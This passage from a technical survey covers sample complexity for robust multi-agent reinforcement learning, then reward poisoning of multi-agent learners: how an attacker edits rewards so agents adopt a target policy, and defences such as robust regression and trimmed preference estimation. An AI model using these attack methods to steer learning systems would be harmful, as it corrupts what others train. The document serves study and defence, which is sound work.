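Even when a penalty replaces nature, the agents still need to know the game, and in practice they usually have to estimate at least its transition probabilities from data. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to find an approximate equilibrium with high probability. A sample is usually one observed move from one state to the next. An approximate equilibrium has accuracy $\varepsilon$ if no agent can raise its robust value by more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

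Most of the results assume a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and joint action and samples the next state. For example, a designer could place two cars at an icy junction a thousand times without waiting for them to drive there. Learning this way is easier than learning from a fixed dataset, or from online play, where agents see only the states they reach.

### A small error that overturns an equilibrium

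The fishing game of Shi and colleagues shows how much the small errors in any estimated model can matter. In each round, a fisherman chooses between legal and illegal fishing, and a police officer chooses whether to patrol or stay in. The fisherman's reward for legal fishing is $-1$. Illegal fishing is punished with probability $p$, which gives him a reward of $-20$, and otherwise his reward is 0, so his expected reward is $-20p$. The officer earns 1 by staying in, whatever the fisherman does. Patrolling earns the officer 0 if the fisherman fishes legally and $3-2p$ on average if he fishes illegally.

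The fisherman therefore breaks the law when $p$ is below 0.05, and the officer patrols only if the fisherman breaks it. In the robust version, each player allows for an error of 0.005 in $p$. The first two rows of the table show Shi and colleagues' cities, and the last two apply the same rule to other values.

| Nominal $p$ | Illegal fishing, expected | Ordinary equilibrium | Illegal fishing, worst case | Robust equilibrium |
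|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 (city A) | −0.98 | Illegal, patrol | −1.08 | Legal, no patrol |
| 0.051 (city B) | −1.02 | Legal, no patrol | −1.12 | Legal, no patrol |
| 0.044 | −0.88 | Illegal, patrol | −0.98 | Illegal, patrol |
| 0.046 | −0.92 | Illegal, patrol | −1.02 | Legal, no patrol |

In city A, the fisherman gains only 0.02 per round by fishing illegally, but collects 100 punishments and loses the licence after about 2,040 rounds on average. The robust equilibrium is the same in both cities. But robustness only moves the tipping point from 0.05 to 0.045, so two cities on either side of 0.045 would still have opposite robust equilibria.

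The probability $p$ affects both the transitions and the rewards, but the fisherman's choices earn the same in every state, even after the licence is gone, so errors in the transitions don't affect anyone's return. Shi and colleagues note that only the uncertainty in the rewards affects the robust values here.

Estimating $p$ closely takes a lot of data. An estimate in city A would need about 190,000 observed rounds of illegal fishing to lie two standard errors below 0.05. The robust equilibrium needs only about 12,000, because 0.049 is further from 0.045 than from 0.05. An approximate equilibrium can require far less data, since choosing the wrong side of the tipping point reduces the fisherman's expected reward so little. But its guarantee covers only what a player could gain by deviating, not whether the fisherman keeps the licence.

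### Robust Nash value iteration from samples

Shi and colleagues' algorithm, distributionally robust Nash value iteration (DR-NVI), is for games with a fixed number of steps $H$:

1. Query the simulator $N$ times for every step, state and joint action.
2. Estimate each transition probability by how often that next state came up.
3. Start at the last step. For each agent, state and joint action, add the reward to the worst-case expected value of the next state.
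4. Find an equilibrium of the resulting stage game in each state, and make each agent's expected payoff its value there.
5. Move one step earlier and return to step 3.

Step 4 can compute a Nash equilibrium, a coarse correlated equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its action, even after seeing which action the joint distribution assigned to it.

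The uncertainty set in step 3 uses total variation distance, which means that nature may move up to a fraction $\sigma$ of the probability from some next states to others. Suppose three next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 and have estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their expected value is 6.8. With $\sigma=0.1$, nature moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst, which lowers the value to 5.8. In general, the algorithm finds the worst case by searching over a single number $\alpha$ instead of over all distributions:

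$$\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')=\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\min\{V(s'),\alpha\}-\sigma\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\},$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated distribution and $\alpha$ lies between the lowest and highest values. Here the best $\alpha$ is 10, which gives 6.8 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.8.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples that DR-NVI needs is, up to constants and logarithms,

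$$\frac{S H^3 D\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad D=\min\{H,\,1/\sigma\},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A_i$ is the number of actions of agent $i$, and $\sigma$ is now the smallest of the agents' uncertainty levels. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

More uncertainty reduces the amount of data required. At every step, nature can send the game to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ from any state, so the current state matters less. The gap in value between the best and worst states can't exceed $1/\sigma$, and smaller gaps are easier to estimate. The comparable method for ordinary games needs $SH^4\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so robustness requires no extra data and can even reduce the amount needed, though a high $\sigma$ makes the agents more cautious.

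The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of agents because the formula includes the product $\prod_i A_i$, the number of joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and a sixth agent makes it a million. Researchers call this the curse of multiagency. Shi and colleagues also proved a lower bound for their way of sampling, which has the same formula but replaces the product with the size of the largest single action set. For the five agents, that size is 10 instead of 100,000, so their results left a gap of a factor of 10,000 between the upper and lower bounds.

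### Three ways around the joint actions

In ordinary games, algorithms had already closed most of this gap for coarse correlated equilibria. Each agent learns the values of its own actions while the others draw theirs from their current policies, so the algorithm doesn't have to try every combination of actions. This works because an expected value is linear in the transition probabilities, so estimates from single samples average to the correct value. The worst case under total variation is not linear, so the same average can be wrong. The earlier Q-learning example had two equally likely next states, worth 0 and 1, and let half the probability move. Worst-case values computed from single samples averaged 0.25, although the true worst case was 0.

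One solution is to choose an uncertainty set for which the worst case is linear. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) uses a contamination set, in which nature picks the next state with probability $R$ and the nominal model applies otherwise. The worst-case value is $1-R$ times the nominal expected value plus $R$ times the lowest value of any state. With $R=0.5$, it is 0.25 in the example, which equals the average of the single-sample estimates. The paper's algorithm needs only $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples, with $R$ in place of $\sigma$. For the five agents, $\sum_i A_i$ is 50.

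This set makes the problem easy partly because it changes the game so little. The lowest value is the same for every joint action, so adding it does not affect anyone's choice. The problem then reduces to an ordinary game with a discount factor of $1-R$. Two-player zero-sum games stay easy for the same reason, and Jiao and Li's algorithm also finds a robust Nash equilibrium in them.

A second approach keeps total variation but changes what nature can perturb. Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, average the nominal transitions over the other agents' actions, then let nature shift the average. They call this uncertainty set fictitious because it depends on the other agents' policies. They justify it with findings from behavioural economics that people treat the combined behaviour of others as a single risk. Their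 bound also contains the sum of the action-set sizes, but grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$.

The fictitious set is at least as pessimistic as the standard set of the same size. Suppose the partner in the example turns left or right with probability one half each, and the turn determines which of the two next states follows. In the standard set, nature can shift half the probability after each joint action, so the worst-case values are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. In the fictitious set, nature can take the entire half from the good outcome, so the value is 0.

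Wang showed in November 2026 that neither change is necessary. Wang's algorithm works backward from the end of the game, and at each step and state the agents play the stage game many times. In each round they draw one joint action from their current mixed strategies, and the algorithm samples $n$ next states from the simulator for that joint action only. Every agent computes a worst-case value from these same samples, using its own uncertainty level, and adjusts the probability of the action it just played. The strategies from all the rounds together form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

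The batch solves the problem with single samples. If the values of the next states span a range of $w$, the average error of the worst-case estimate is at most $w/(2\sqrt n)$, however many states there are. The algorithm needs

$$\frac{S H^5D^4\max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples, again up to constants and logarithms. Both the number of rounds and the batch size grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, which explains the fourth power.

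### Fixed datasets and online play

Without a simulator, the agents cannot choose what to observe. In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) find a robust Nash equilibrium from a fixed dataset by allowing for both errors in the estimated model and changes in the environment. The data must cover equilibrium play and each agent's possible deviations from it, under both the nominal model and the perturbed ones. The error then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded episodes.

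Later papers restate this bound in different ways. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives it as $C S^2H^4\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ measures how poor the data's coverage is. If all states and joint actions are equally common in the data, $C$ is about $S\prod_i A_i$, and the bound matches Jiao and Li's version, which contains the square of $\prod_i A_i$. Shi and colleagues' version contains the cube. For the five agents, the square is $10^{10}$ and the cube is $10^{15}$.

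Farhat and colleagues study agents that learn online. Their algorithm plans for the worst case but adds a bonus for rarely tried joint actions to encourage exploration. They prove that this cannot always work under total variation, because the worst-case transitions may lead to states that never occur in training. Their guarantee therefore assumes that the game has failure states, such as a wrecked car, which an agent cannot leave and where it earns nothing. The worst transition then leads to a failure state, whose value is known to be zero without any data.

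Farhat and colleagues also argued that the data robust agents need may always depend on the number of joint actions, because finding the worst case requires the whole transition model. Wang's algorithm avoids this dependence when a simulator is available and the goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Farhat and colleagues' lower bound is for online learning of Nash equilibria, where Wang notes that exponential growth is expected even without uncertainty.

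*Decentralized Robust V-learning for Solving Markov Games with Model Uncertainty* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) learns online without needing data that grows with the product of the agents' action counts, but its main result allows only transition errors of up to $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$. With $S=100$ states, $H=10$ steps and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the limit is 0.00005. Errors that small change a return by at most about 0.005, so an accurate ordinary equilibrium would already be robust enough.

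For games with too many states to list, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* describes each agent's situation by $d$ numerical features and assumes that average transitions and rewards are linear in them. The algorithm queries at most $d(d+1)/2$ well-chosen situations per agent and extends the results to the rest by regression. This helps only if $d$ is small, because the bound grows with $d^3$. In an ordinary table, $d$ equals $S\max_i A_i$. The paper's online version also lets the agents train in an environment set to approximate worst-case conditions, which would not be possible for many real systems.

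The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the factor due to the action sets for five agents with ten actions each.

| Work | Equilibrium | Uncertainty set | Data access | Samples | Action factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues | Nash | Total variation | Fixed dataset | $CS^2H^4\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000, times coverage |
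| Ma and colleagues | Correlated | Very small sets | Online | $SH^5(\max_i A_i)^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | 100 |
| Shi and colleagues | Nash, correlated, coarse correlated | Total variation | Simulator | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000 |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Coarse correlated | Total variation, fictitious | Simulator | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 50 |
| Jiao and Li | Coarse correlated | Contamination | Simulator | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 50 |
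| Farhat and colleagues | Nash, correlated, coarse correlated | Total variation, with failure states | Online | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000 |
| *Taming the Curses of Multiagency* | Coarse correlated | Total variation, fictitious | Simulator | $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ | Depends on $d$ |
| Wang | Coarse correlated | Total variation | Simulator | $SH^5D^4\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 10 |

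Wang's sample bound has a smaller action factor than Shi and colleagues' bound for DR-NVI, but it is lower overall only when the number of joint actions, divided by the size of the largest action set, exceeds $H^2D^3/\varepsilon^2$. With 10 steps, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, that threshold is 50,000. Five agents with ten actions each have a ratio of 10,000, so DR-NVI's bound is lower. Adding a sixth agent raises the ratio to 100,000, and Wang's becomes lower.

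The constants are also large. For five agents in a game with 100 states, at 95% confidence, Wang's formulas for the number of rounds and the batch size give about $1.6\times10^{16}$ queries. Results like these describe how the data requirement grows, but they don't indicate how many samples a working system would use.

### When the rewards are uncertain

All of these guarantees are for uncertain transitions, and most of the papers assume the rewards are known. If the nominal rewards and their error ranges are known, uncertain rewards require no extra samples. When the errors are independent, each agent runs the same algorithm on the lowest rewards its error ranges allow.

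If only the rewards are uncertain, learners can use an algorithm for ordinary games. According to Shi, Gai and colleagues, the best such algorithm finds a coarse correlated equilibrium with $SH^4\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Independent reward errors therefore don't make the sample requirement depend on the number of joint actions, a dependence that Wang removed for uncertain transitions. Linked reward errors require no extra samples either, because the penalty depends only on the policies and the known uncertainty set. However, linked errors can make the stage games harder to solve.

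If the agents must also estimate the nominal rewards, the cost is still modest, provided that the noise averages to zero. Suppose every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true nominal reward. No robust value is then off by more than $H\eta$, so an equilibrium of the estimated game has a gap of at most $2H\eta$. Keeping the gap below $\varepsilon$ requires $\eta=\varepsilon/(2H)$. For readings between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of readings per reward as

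$$n=\frac{2H^2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of missing that accuracy for one reward. Over all steps, states and joint actions, this comes to about $SH^3\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ readings, no more than DR-NVI needs for the transitions. A simulator can return a reward and a next state in the same query.

An unknown error range is a different problem, because data from the nominal environment contain no information about it. Suppose a simulator always returns the nominal rewards of the risky/safe game. At deployment, those rewards may be correct, or they may be wrong by as much as the full errors. The simulator's output is the same in both cases, so an algorithm has no basis for choosing a different policy for each.

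Let $q$ be the probability that an agent plays risky under the policies the algorithm returns. In the first world, switching to always playing risky gains the agent at least 2 whenever it would have played safe, or at least $2(1-q)$ on average. In the second, switching to always playing safe raises its robust value by $2q$. The two gains add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is at least 1. No policy is therefore close to an equilibrium in both worlds, and more samples would not help.

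The fishing game has the same limitation, because Shi and colleagues chose the range of 0.005 themselves. If they had chosen 0.0005, the worst-case cost of illegal fishing in city A would be 0.99, and the robust equilibrium would be illegal fishing with patrols. A confidence interval for $p$ can't replace the chosen range, because it shrinks as data from one city accumulate, while the difference between that city and another stays the same.

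Learning the range requires rewards from several deployments. Even then, if a designer sets each reward's limit at the largest error seen in 19 comparable deployments, the error in that reward has up to a 5% chance of exceeding the limit in the twentieth. With many rewards, the chance that at least one error exceeds its limit can be much higher.

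## Tampered rewards in the training data

A designer who estimates an error range from records of past deployments has to trust those records. If someone has altered them, both the estimated rewards and the estimated range can be badly wrong. Reward poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the rewards that agents learn from. Most of the defences below assume that the attacker can change only a limited share of the data but can change each entry by any amount.

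### How an attacker steers several learners

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who edits the rewards in a fixed dataset to make the agents adopt a target policy, while trying to keep the total size of the edits small. To ensure success, the attacker makes every agent's target action dominant, meaning that it beats the agent's other actions whatever the other agents do. The attack then works on any agents that avoid dominated actions, even if they don't try to predict how the others will behave.

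Wu and colleagues use a small game to show why the attacker should treat the learners jointly. The first number in each cell is player 1's reward and the second is player 2's.

| Player 1 / player 2 | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Second action | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the attacker wants both players to choose the first action. That action already earns each player 1 more than the second, whatever the other player does, so the attacker doesn't have to change anything.

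An attacker who treated each player as a lone learner, which compares the average rewards of its own two actions and ignores what its partner did, would miss this. Suppose the dataset has 20 records: nine in which only player 1 chose the first action, nine in which only player 2 did, and one for each of the other two outcomes. For each player, the first action then averages 1.2 and the second 1.8. To reverse that order for both players, the attacker would need edits adding up to more than 12. The free attack works because Wu and colleagues assume that each learner sees the joint action as well as its own reward. A learner that ignored its partner would choose the second action.

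Wu and colleagues show that linear programming can find the attack that changes the rewards least, even against learners that allow for statistical uncertainty. The attack requires every joint action to appear in the data in every state. If one is missing, the attacker has no record to edit, and some learners may assume something about it that makes the attack fail. Complete data therefore help the attacker as well as the defender. Making the target actions dominant can also require large changes to the rewards. In the worst case, the total change grows with the number of combinations of the other agents' actions, which is 10,000 for five agents with ten actions each.

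Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who intercepts rewards while the agents are learning. They prove that attacks on rewards alone sometimes fail if the altered average rewards must stay between 0 and 1, like the original ones. To keep the total tampering from growing in proportion to the length of training, the attacker has to leave the rewards unchanged whenever the agents follow the target policy. If the target action earns some agent 0, the attacker cannot make that agent's alternatives look worse.

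An attacker who ignores the known reward range can always succeed, for example by replacing the rewards for all non-target actions with $-H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Checking that every reward lies within the range easily detects such rewards, so it is a simple first defence. However, it does not detect false rewards within the range or stop an attacker who can override the agents' actions as well as their rewards. Liu and Lai show that such an attacker can enforce any target policy that earns every agent a positive reward.

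### Why a fixed uncertainty set fails

Suppose a dataset contains ten records of an action, each with a reward of 1, and an attacker changes one reward to 100. The mean rises to 10.9. An uncertainty set centred on the mean would have to allow for an error of 9.9 to include the true reward. If the attacker had written 1,000 instead, the error would be 99.9, so no width chosen in advance is safe. Knowing the range of possible rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a set that covers the whole range for every action gives every action the same worst case.

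The attacker in this example can change only a limited number of records, so a defence should use an estimate that a few altered records cannot shift far. The median of the ten rewards is still 1, and it would stay at 1 if the attacker changed four of them. No estimator can work once altered records outnumber unaltered ones, so the theory requires a corruption level $\epsilon$ below one half.

Robust estimates still have some error, because an attacker can choose changes that do not stand out. If rewards follow a normal distribution and an attacker replaces the lowest 10% of them with high ones, the median moves up to the old 60th percentile, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations. Replacing the lowest 1% shifts it by 0.025. The error is roughly proportional to the corrupted fraction $\epsilon$, and collecting more data at the same $\epsilon$ does not reduce it.

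The attacker can also concentrate its changes on one action. If that action makes up 2% of the records and the attacker may alter 1% of the dataset, it can alter half of the records for that action. A good defence therefore depends on both the estimator and how well the data cover each action that matters.

Worst-case planning can still work if the agent derives the uncertainty set from the attack. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) do this in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* for a single agent whose attacker can change every reward. They assume the attacker made the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that puts the target policy ahead by a certain margin. An action that trails the target by exactly that margin is suspicious because the attacker may have widened the gap and stopped once it was large enough, whereas the attacker had no reason to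 change the rewards for an action that trails by more.

For example, suppose the margin is 0.1 and the agent sees rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.3 for three actions in a single state. The second action is suspicious because its reward is exactly 0.1 below the first. If the attacker tampered with it, the smallest change was to raise the first reward and lower the second by the same amount, which leaves their average unchanged. An agent that plays these two actions equally often is therefore guaranteed an average reward of 0.95, whereas one that always plays the first action has no guaranteed minimum.

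In a simulated chain of four states, the attacker's target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defence's policy scored 0.03, and the best possible policy scored 0.34. The defence depends on guessing the attacker's objective correctly. If it is set to a margin of 0.1 and the attacker used 0.15, it will not flag the right actions as suspect.

### Robust regression in zero-sum games

A 2024 paper by Nika and colleagues makes no assumption about what the attacker wants. Its dataset contains $K$ recorded $H$-step games between two players with opposed interests. Each record consists of a state, both players' actions, the reward and the next state. The attacker may falsify any part of a record, including the states and actions, in up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records.

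The game is linear, so average rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ numerical features $\phi(s,a,b)$ of the state and the two actions. An ordinary table has one feature for each entry. In a linear game, every Q-value is a weighted sum of the features, so the learner only has to estimate $d$ weights by regression. Ordinary least squares would let a few extreme records ruin the weights, so the algorithm uses robust regression and works backwards from the last step:

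1. For each record, add the reward to the estimated value of the next state. Do this once with a low estimate of that value and once with a high one.
2. Use robust regression to find weights $\underline\omega_h$ that predict the low totals and weights $\overline\omega_h$ that predict the high ones.
3. Subtract a margin $\Gamma_h$ from the low predictions and add it to the high ones:

$$\underline Q_h=\phi^\top\underline\omega_h-\Gamma_h,\qquad \overline Q_h=\phi^\top\overline\omega_h+\Gamma_h.$$

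4. Solve the zero-sum game with payoffs $\underline Q_h$ and keep player 1's policy. Solve the one with payoffs $\overline Q_h$ and keep player 2's.
5. Use the values of these two games as the low and high estimates for the step before.

Each player plans pessimistically, so player 1, who maximises the reward, uses low value estimates, and player 2, who minimises it, uses high ones. The margin of pessimism is larger for feature combinations that are rare in the data, which steers both players away from play that the data covers poorly. With high probability, the true Nash gap is no larger than the difference between the high and low estimates at the first step.

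In robust Markov games, pessimism removes the zero-sum structure and can make an equilibrium hard to find. Neither problem arises here, because the players are uncertain about a single true game that is zero-sum. The algorithm solves two separate games, each with one payoff table for both players, and linear programming can solve both.

How well this works depends on coverage. Uniform coverage means that the data contain enough variation in every direction of the feature space. Unilateral coverage is the minimum needed to check an equilibrium, even in clean data: records of equilibrium play and of each player's deviations from it. (For linear games, the 2024 paper uses a closely related condition called low relative uncertainty, which is equivalent in a table.)

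Uniform coverage requires much more data than unilateral coverage. In a one-shot game with five agents and ten actions each, uniform coverage requires data on all 100,000 joint actions. If every agent plays a single action in equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires data on only 46, namely the equilibrium and nine deviations for each agent.

Nika and colleagues prove four bounds on the Nash gap, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

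| Coverage | What the attacker may alter | Error from corruption | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, after the attack | Anything | $H^2d\,\epsilon$ | $H^{3/2}f(d)/\sqrt K$ |
| Unilateral, after the attack | Rewards and next states | $H^2d\,\epsilon$ | $H^2d^{3/2}/\sqrt K$ |
| Unilateral, before the attack | Anything | $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt\epsilon$ | $H^2d^{3/2}/\sqrt K$ |
| Unilateral, before the attack, no feature vector close to zero | Anything | $H^2d^3\,\epsilon$ | $H^2d^3/\sqrt K$ |

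Here $f(d)$ is a polynomial. The results in the first two rows assume that the data still have good coverage after the attack. This is a strong assumption, since a clever attacker would overwrite the very records of deviations from the equilibrium that coverage depends on. The results in the last two rows require good coverage only in the original data.

More data shrinks the last column but not the error from corruption. Nika and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below the order of $Hd\epsilon$. The factor $d$ appears because the attacker can concentrate all its changes on the entry with the fewest records. In a table with 100 entries and 10,000 records, some entry has at most 100 records. An attacker who may alter 1% of the dataset can replace all of them, leaving the learner with no uncorrupted data about that entry.

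The bounds are informative only at low corruption levels. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than $H$ by deviating, so a bound above $H$ is uninformative. With 10 steps and 10 features, and ignoring constants, the bound for uniform coverage falls below $H$ when $\epsilon$ is under 0.01. The bound in the third row does so only when $\epsilon$ is under 0.00001, or one altered record in 100,000, and the bound in the fourth row only when $\epsilon$ is under 0.0001.

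The learner also needs to know an upper bound on $\epsilon$. Nika and colleagues show that, without uniform coverage, any algorithm that succeeds on clean data can fail badly on altered data if it doesn't know the corruption level, because a few surprising records may be the only accurate evidence about a rarely visited part of the game, or they may all be false. The paper is inconsistent about uniform coverage. It states in one place that the algorithm doesn't need to know $\epsilon$, since its margin is zero, and in another that the algorithm's robust regression step does.

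### Learning rewards from altered preferences

In 2026, Nika and colleagues extended this work to any number of agents with any mixture of interests, and to data that record only which of two stretches of play, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, each agent prefers. The attacker may alter the preference labels, the stretches of play or both. The game is again linear. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that agent $i$ prefers $\tau$ depends on the difference between the total rewards:

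$$\Pr(\tau\text{ preferred to }\tau')=\sigma\big(R_i(\tau)-R_i(\tau')\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If one stretch is worth 2 more than the other, the agent prefers it 88% of the time. The learner infers the rewards from these percentages, which is logistic regression when the rewards are linear.

**Trimmed estimation.** The first stage fits each agent's reward weights while ignoring the samples that fit worst:

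1. Split the samples in half. Use the first half to estimate how the differences in features between the two stretches vary, with a method that resists outliers.
2. Rescale the differences in the second half so that they vary equally in every direction, and filter out the extreme ones.
3. Start with weights of zero, and keep the share $1-\epsilon$ of the samples that the current weights explain best.
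4. Refit the weights to those samples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the fit stops improving by more than a small tolerance.

The same idea, applied to the ten rewards above, would drop the 100 and average the nine 1s. Preferences are harder to handle, because an honest agent sometimes prefers the worse stretch. Suppose many samples all compare the same two stretches, whose true difference in reward is 2. The table gives the estimated difference.

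| Tampering | 1%, no trimming | 1%, trimmed | 10%, no trimming | 10%, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Labels switched to the worse stretch | 1.91 | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.88 |
| Labels switched to the better stretch | 2.10 | 2.19 | 3.93 | As high as the model allows |

Trimming repairs the second kind of tampering but exaggerates the preference in the other two rows, because it discards honest labels that favour the worse stretch. It should do better when the gap in value between the two stretches varies across comparisons. If one stretch is worth 5 more than the other, fewer than 1% of honest labels favour the worse one, so most labels that do are false, and trimming removes them first.

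It is unclear how much trimming helps in this setting. The labels take only two values and the features have limited length, so no single sample can shift an ordinary logistic fit very far. With uniform coverage, the error of an ordinary fit should also be roughly proportional to $\epsilon$.

**Confidence sets.** The second stage accounts for the error that remains in the trimmed estimate. With uniform coverage, the learner considers all weights within a distance of the estimate that grows with $\epsilon$. It then takes the highest and lowest reward that these weights allow for each state and joint action. The resulting range resembles an uncertainty set, but its width depends on the corruption level and the coverage rather than on a guess about deployment.

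With unilateral coverage, the data may say nothing about some directions, so the trimmed estimate can be far from the true weights. The learner instead keeps all weights that explain the preferences nearly as well as the estimate does. The allowed loss of fit is

$$\kappa=6\epsilon H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{m}\log\frac{Hm}{\delta},$$

where $m$ is the number of samples and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. With $\epsilon=0.01$, 10 steps and 10 features, the first term alone is about 1.9. On the same scale, a reward of zero everywhere, which predicts every preference by coin toss, can lose at most $2\ln2\approx1.39$. The set therefore always includes the possibility that the agents do not care about anything. The data could begin to rule this out only if $\epsilon$ were below about 0.007.

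Nika and colleagues then search this set for weights that make the Nash gap large, by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that increases it. They cannot calculate this direction because it depends on the unknown equilibrium, so they instead use the difference between the average features of the two policies that produced the recorded play. This substitute is questionable because, if both policies cover equilibrium play equally well, swapping their names reverses the direction even though the game and its equilibria stay the same. The guarantee depends on the paper's argument that the resulting bias is small.

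**Minimising the estimated gap.** In the last stage, the learner looks for the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi)=\sum_i\Big[\overline V_i^{\,\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_0)-\underline V_i^{\,\pi}(s_0)\Big].$$

The first term is a high estimate of what agent $i$ could earn from the initial state $s_0$ with its best reply to the others, and the second is a low estimate of what it earns under $\pi$. Robust regression supplies both, as in the zero-sum algorithm. With high probability, the estimated gap is at least as large as the true one, so a policy with a small estimated gap is close to an equilibrium.

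In the risky/safe game, suppose the learner has estimated the nominal rewards correctly but has few trustworthy records of both agents playing risky. Its error bound is 3 for the reward when both play risky and 0.5 for the other rewards. Within these bounds, an agent may earn as little as 7 or as much as 13 if both play risky, so the estimated gap is 6 per agent and 12 in total. If both play safe, an agent earns at least 5.5 and could earn at most 8.5 by switching to risky, so the estimated gap is 3 per agent and 6 in total. The learner therefore returns the safe policies, although their true gap is 4 and playing risky together is an exact equilibrium. It would return the risky policies if the error bound for both playing risky were below 1.5.

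### Why weaker coverage leads to a square root

The error in the 2026 paper grows almost in proportion to the corruption level $\epsilon$ with uniform coverage, and with $\sqrt\epsilon$ with unilateral coverage. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Reducing the second to 0.01 would require $\epsilon = 0.0001$, or one altered sample in 10,000.

The difference comes from what robust regression can guarantee. If every direction in the feature space accounts for at least a share $\xi$ of the variation in the data, altering a share $\epsilon$ of the samples can shift the estimated weights by only about $\epsilon/\xi$ in any direction. The weights and the predictions for any policy are then accurate.

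Without uniform coverage, some weights may be badly wrong, but the regression still guarantees that its predictions have an average squared error of about $\epsilon$ over the kind of play in the original data. An average squared error of 0.01 can mean an error of 0.1 everywhere, or an error of 1 in one hundredth of the play and none elsewhere, which gives an average error of only 0.01. The learner has no way to distinguish these cases, so the bound has to allow for an average error of 0.1.

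Nobody has shown that an attacker can force an error of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, and Nika and colleagues leave the question open. The fourth bound in their zero-sum paper suggests that the square root can be avoided at least sometimes. Under unilateral coverage, that bound is proportional to $\epsilon$ as long as no feature vector is close to zero, a condition every ordinary table meets, but it has a higher power of $d$.

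The comparison of 0.01 with 0.1 also leaves out large factors. The 2026 paper gives the better rate as $\epsilon^{1-o(1)}$, meaning $\epsilon$ multiplied by a factor that grows slowly as $\epsilon$ shrinks. In the full theorem, that factor includes $\exp\sqrt{\log(n/2\delta\epsilon)}$. For two agents, a corruption level of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this term is about 16, which turns 0.01 into 0.16.

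The theorem also contains a factor of $e^H$, about 22,000 for 10 steps, which the paper's summary of its bounds omits. The factor arises because the size of a difference in rewards is hard to infer from strong preferences. An agent that prefers one stretch to another 99.3% of the time values it about 5 more, and one that prefers it 99.9% of the time values it about 7 more. Changing a few labels in a thousand therefore changes the inferred difference by 2. The problem gets worse with length because longer stretches can differ more in total reward. The proof for unilateral coverage also converts probabilities back into rewards, but the printed bound has no such factor.

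### What a computer can actually run

The 2026 paper's two procedures for finding a Nash equilibrium are intractable because both calculate the estimated gap of every joint policy and return the policy with the smallest gap. A game with 10 states, 10 steps and two agents with two actions each has $2^{200}$ joint policies, or about $10^{60}$, even if the agents never randomise. A cleverer search would not help in general games, because finding a Nash equilibrium in them is computationally hard even when the rewards are known.

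Nika and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm for a coarse correlated equilibrium. It estimates the rewards in the same way as for unilateral coverage, then works backwards through the game, running a learning rule called Optimistic Hedge in each state at each step. Each agent keeps two lists of action probabilities, one for its policy and one for the deviation that would most increase the estimated gap. After every round, it shifts probability in the first list towards actions that lower this gap and in the second towards actions that raise it. The algorithm returns the average of the joint policies over $T_2$ rounds.

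The table shows how the three bounds depend on the number of agents $n$, the corruption level, the number of samples $m$, and the number of uphill steps $T_1$ in the search for reward weights. It leaves out the factors for coverage, features and length.

| Equilibrium | Coverage | Bound on the gap | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Uniform | $n\epsilon^{1-o(1)}+n/\sqrt m$ | Intractable |
| Nash | Unilateral | $n\sqrt\epsilon+n/\sqrt m+n/\sqrt{T_1}$ | Intractable |
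| Coarse correlated | Unilateral | $n\sqrt\epsilon+n/\sqrt m+n/\sqrt{T_1}+n^2/T_2$ | Quasi-polynomial |

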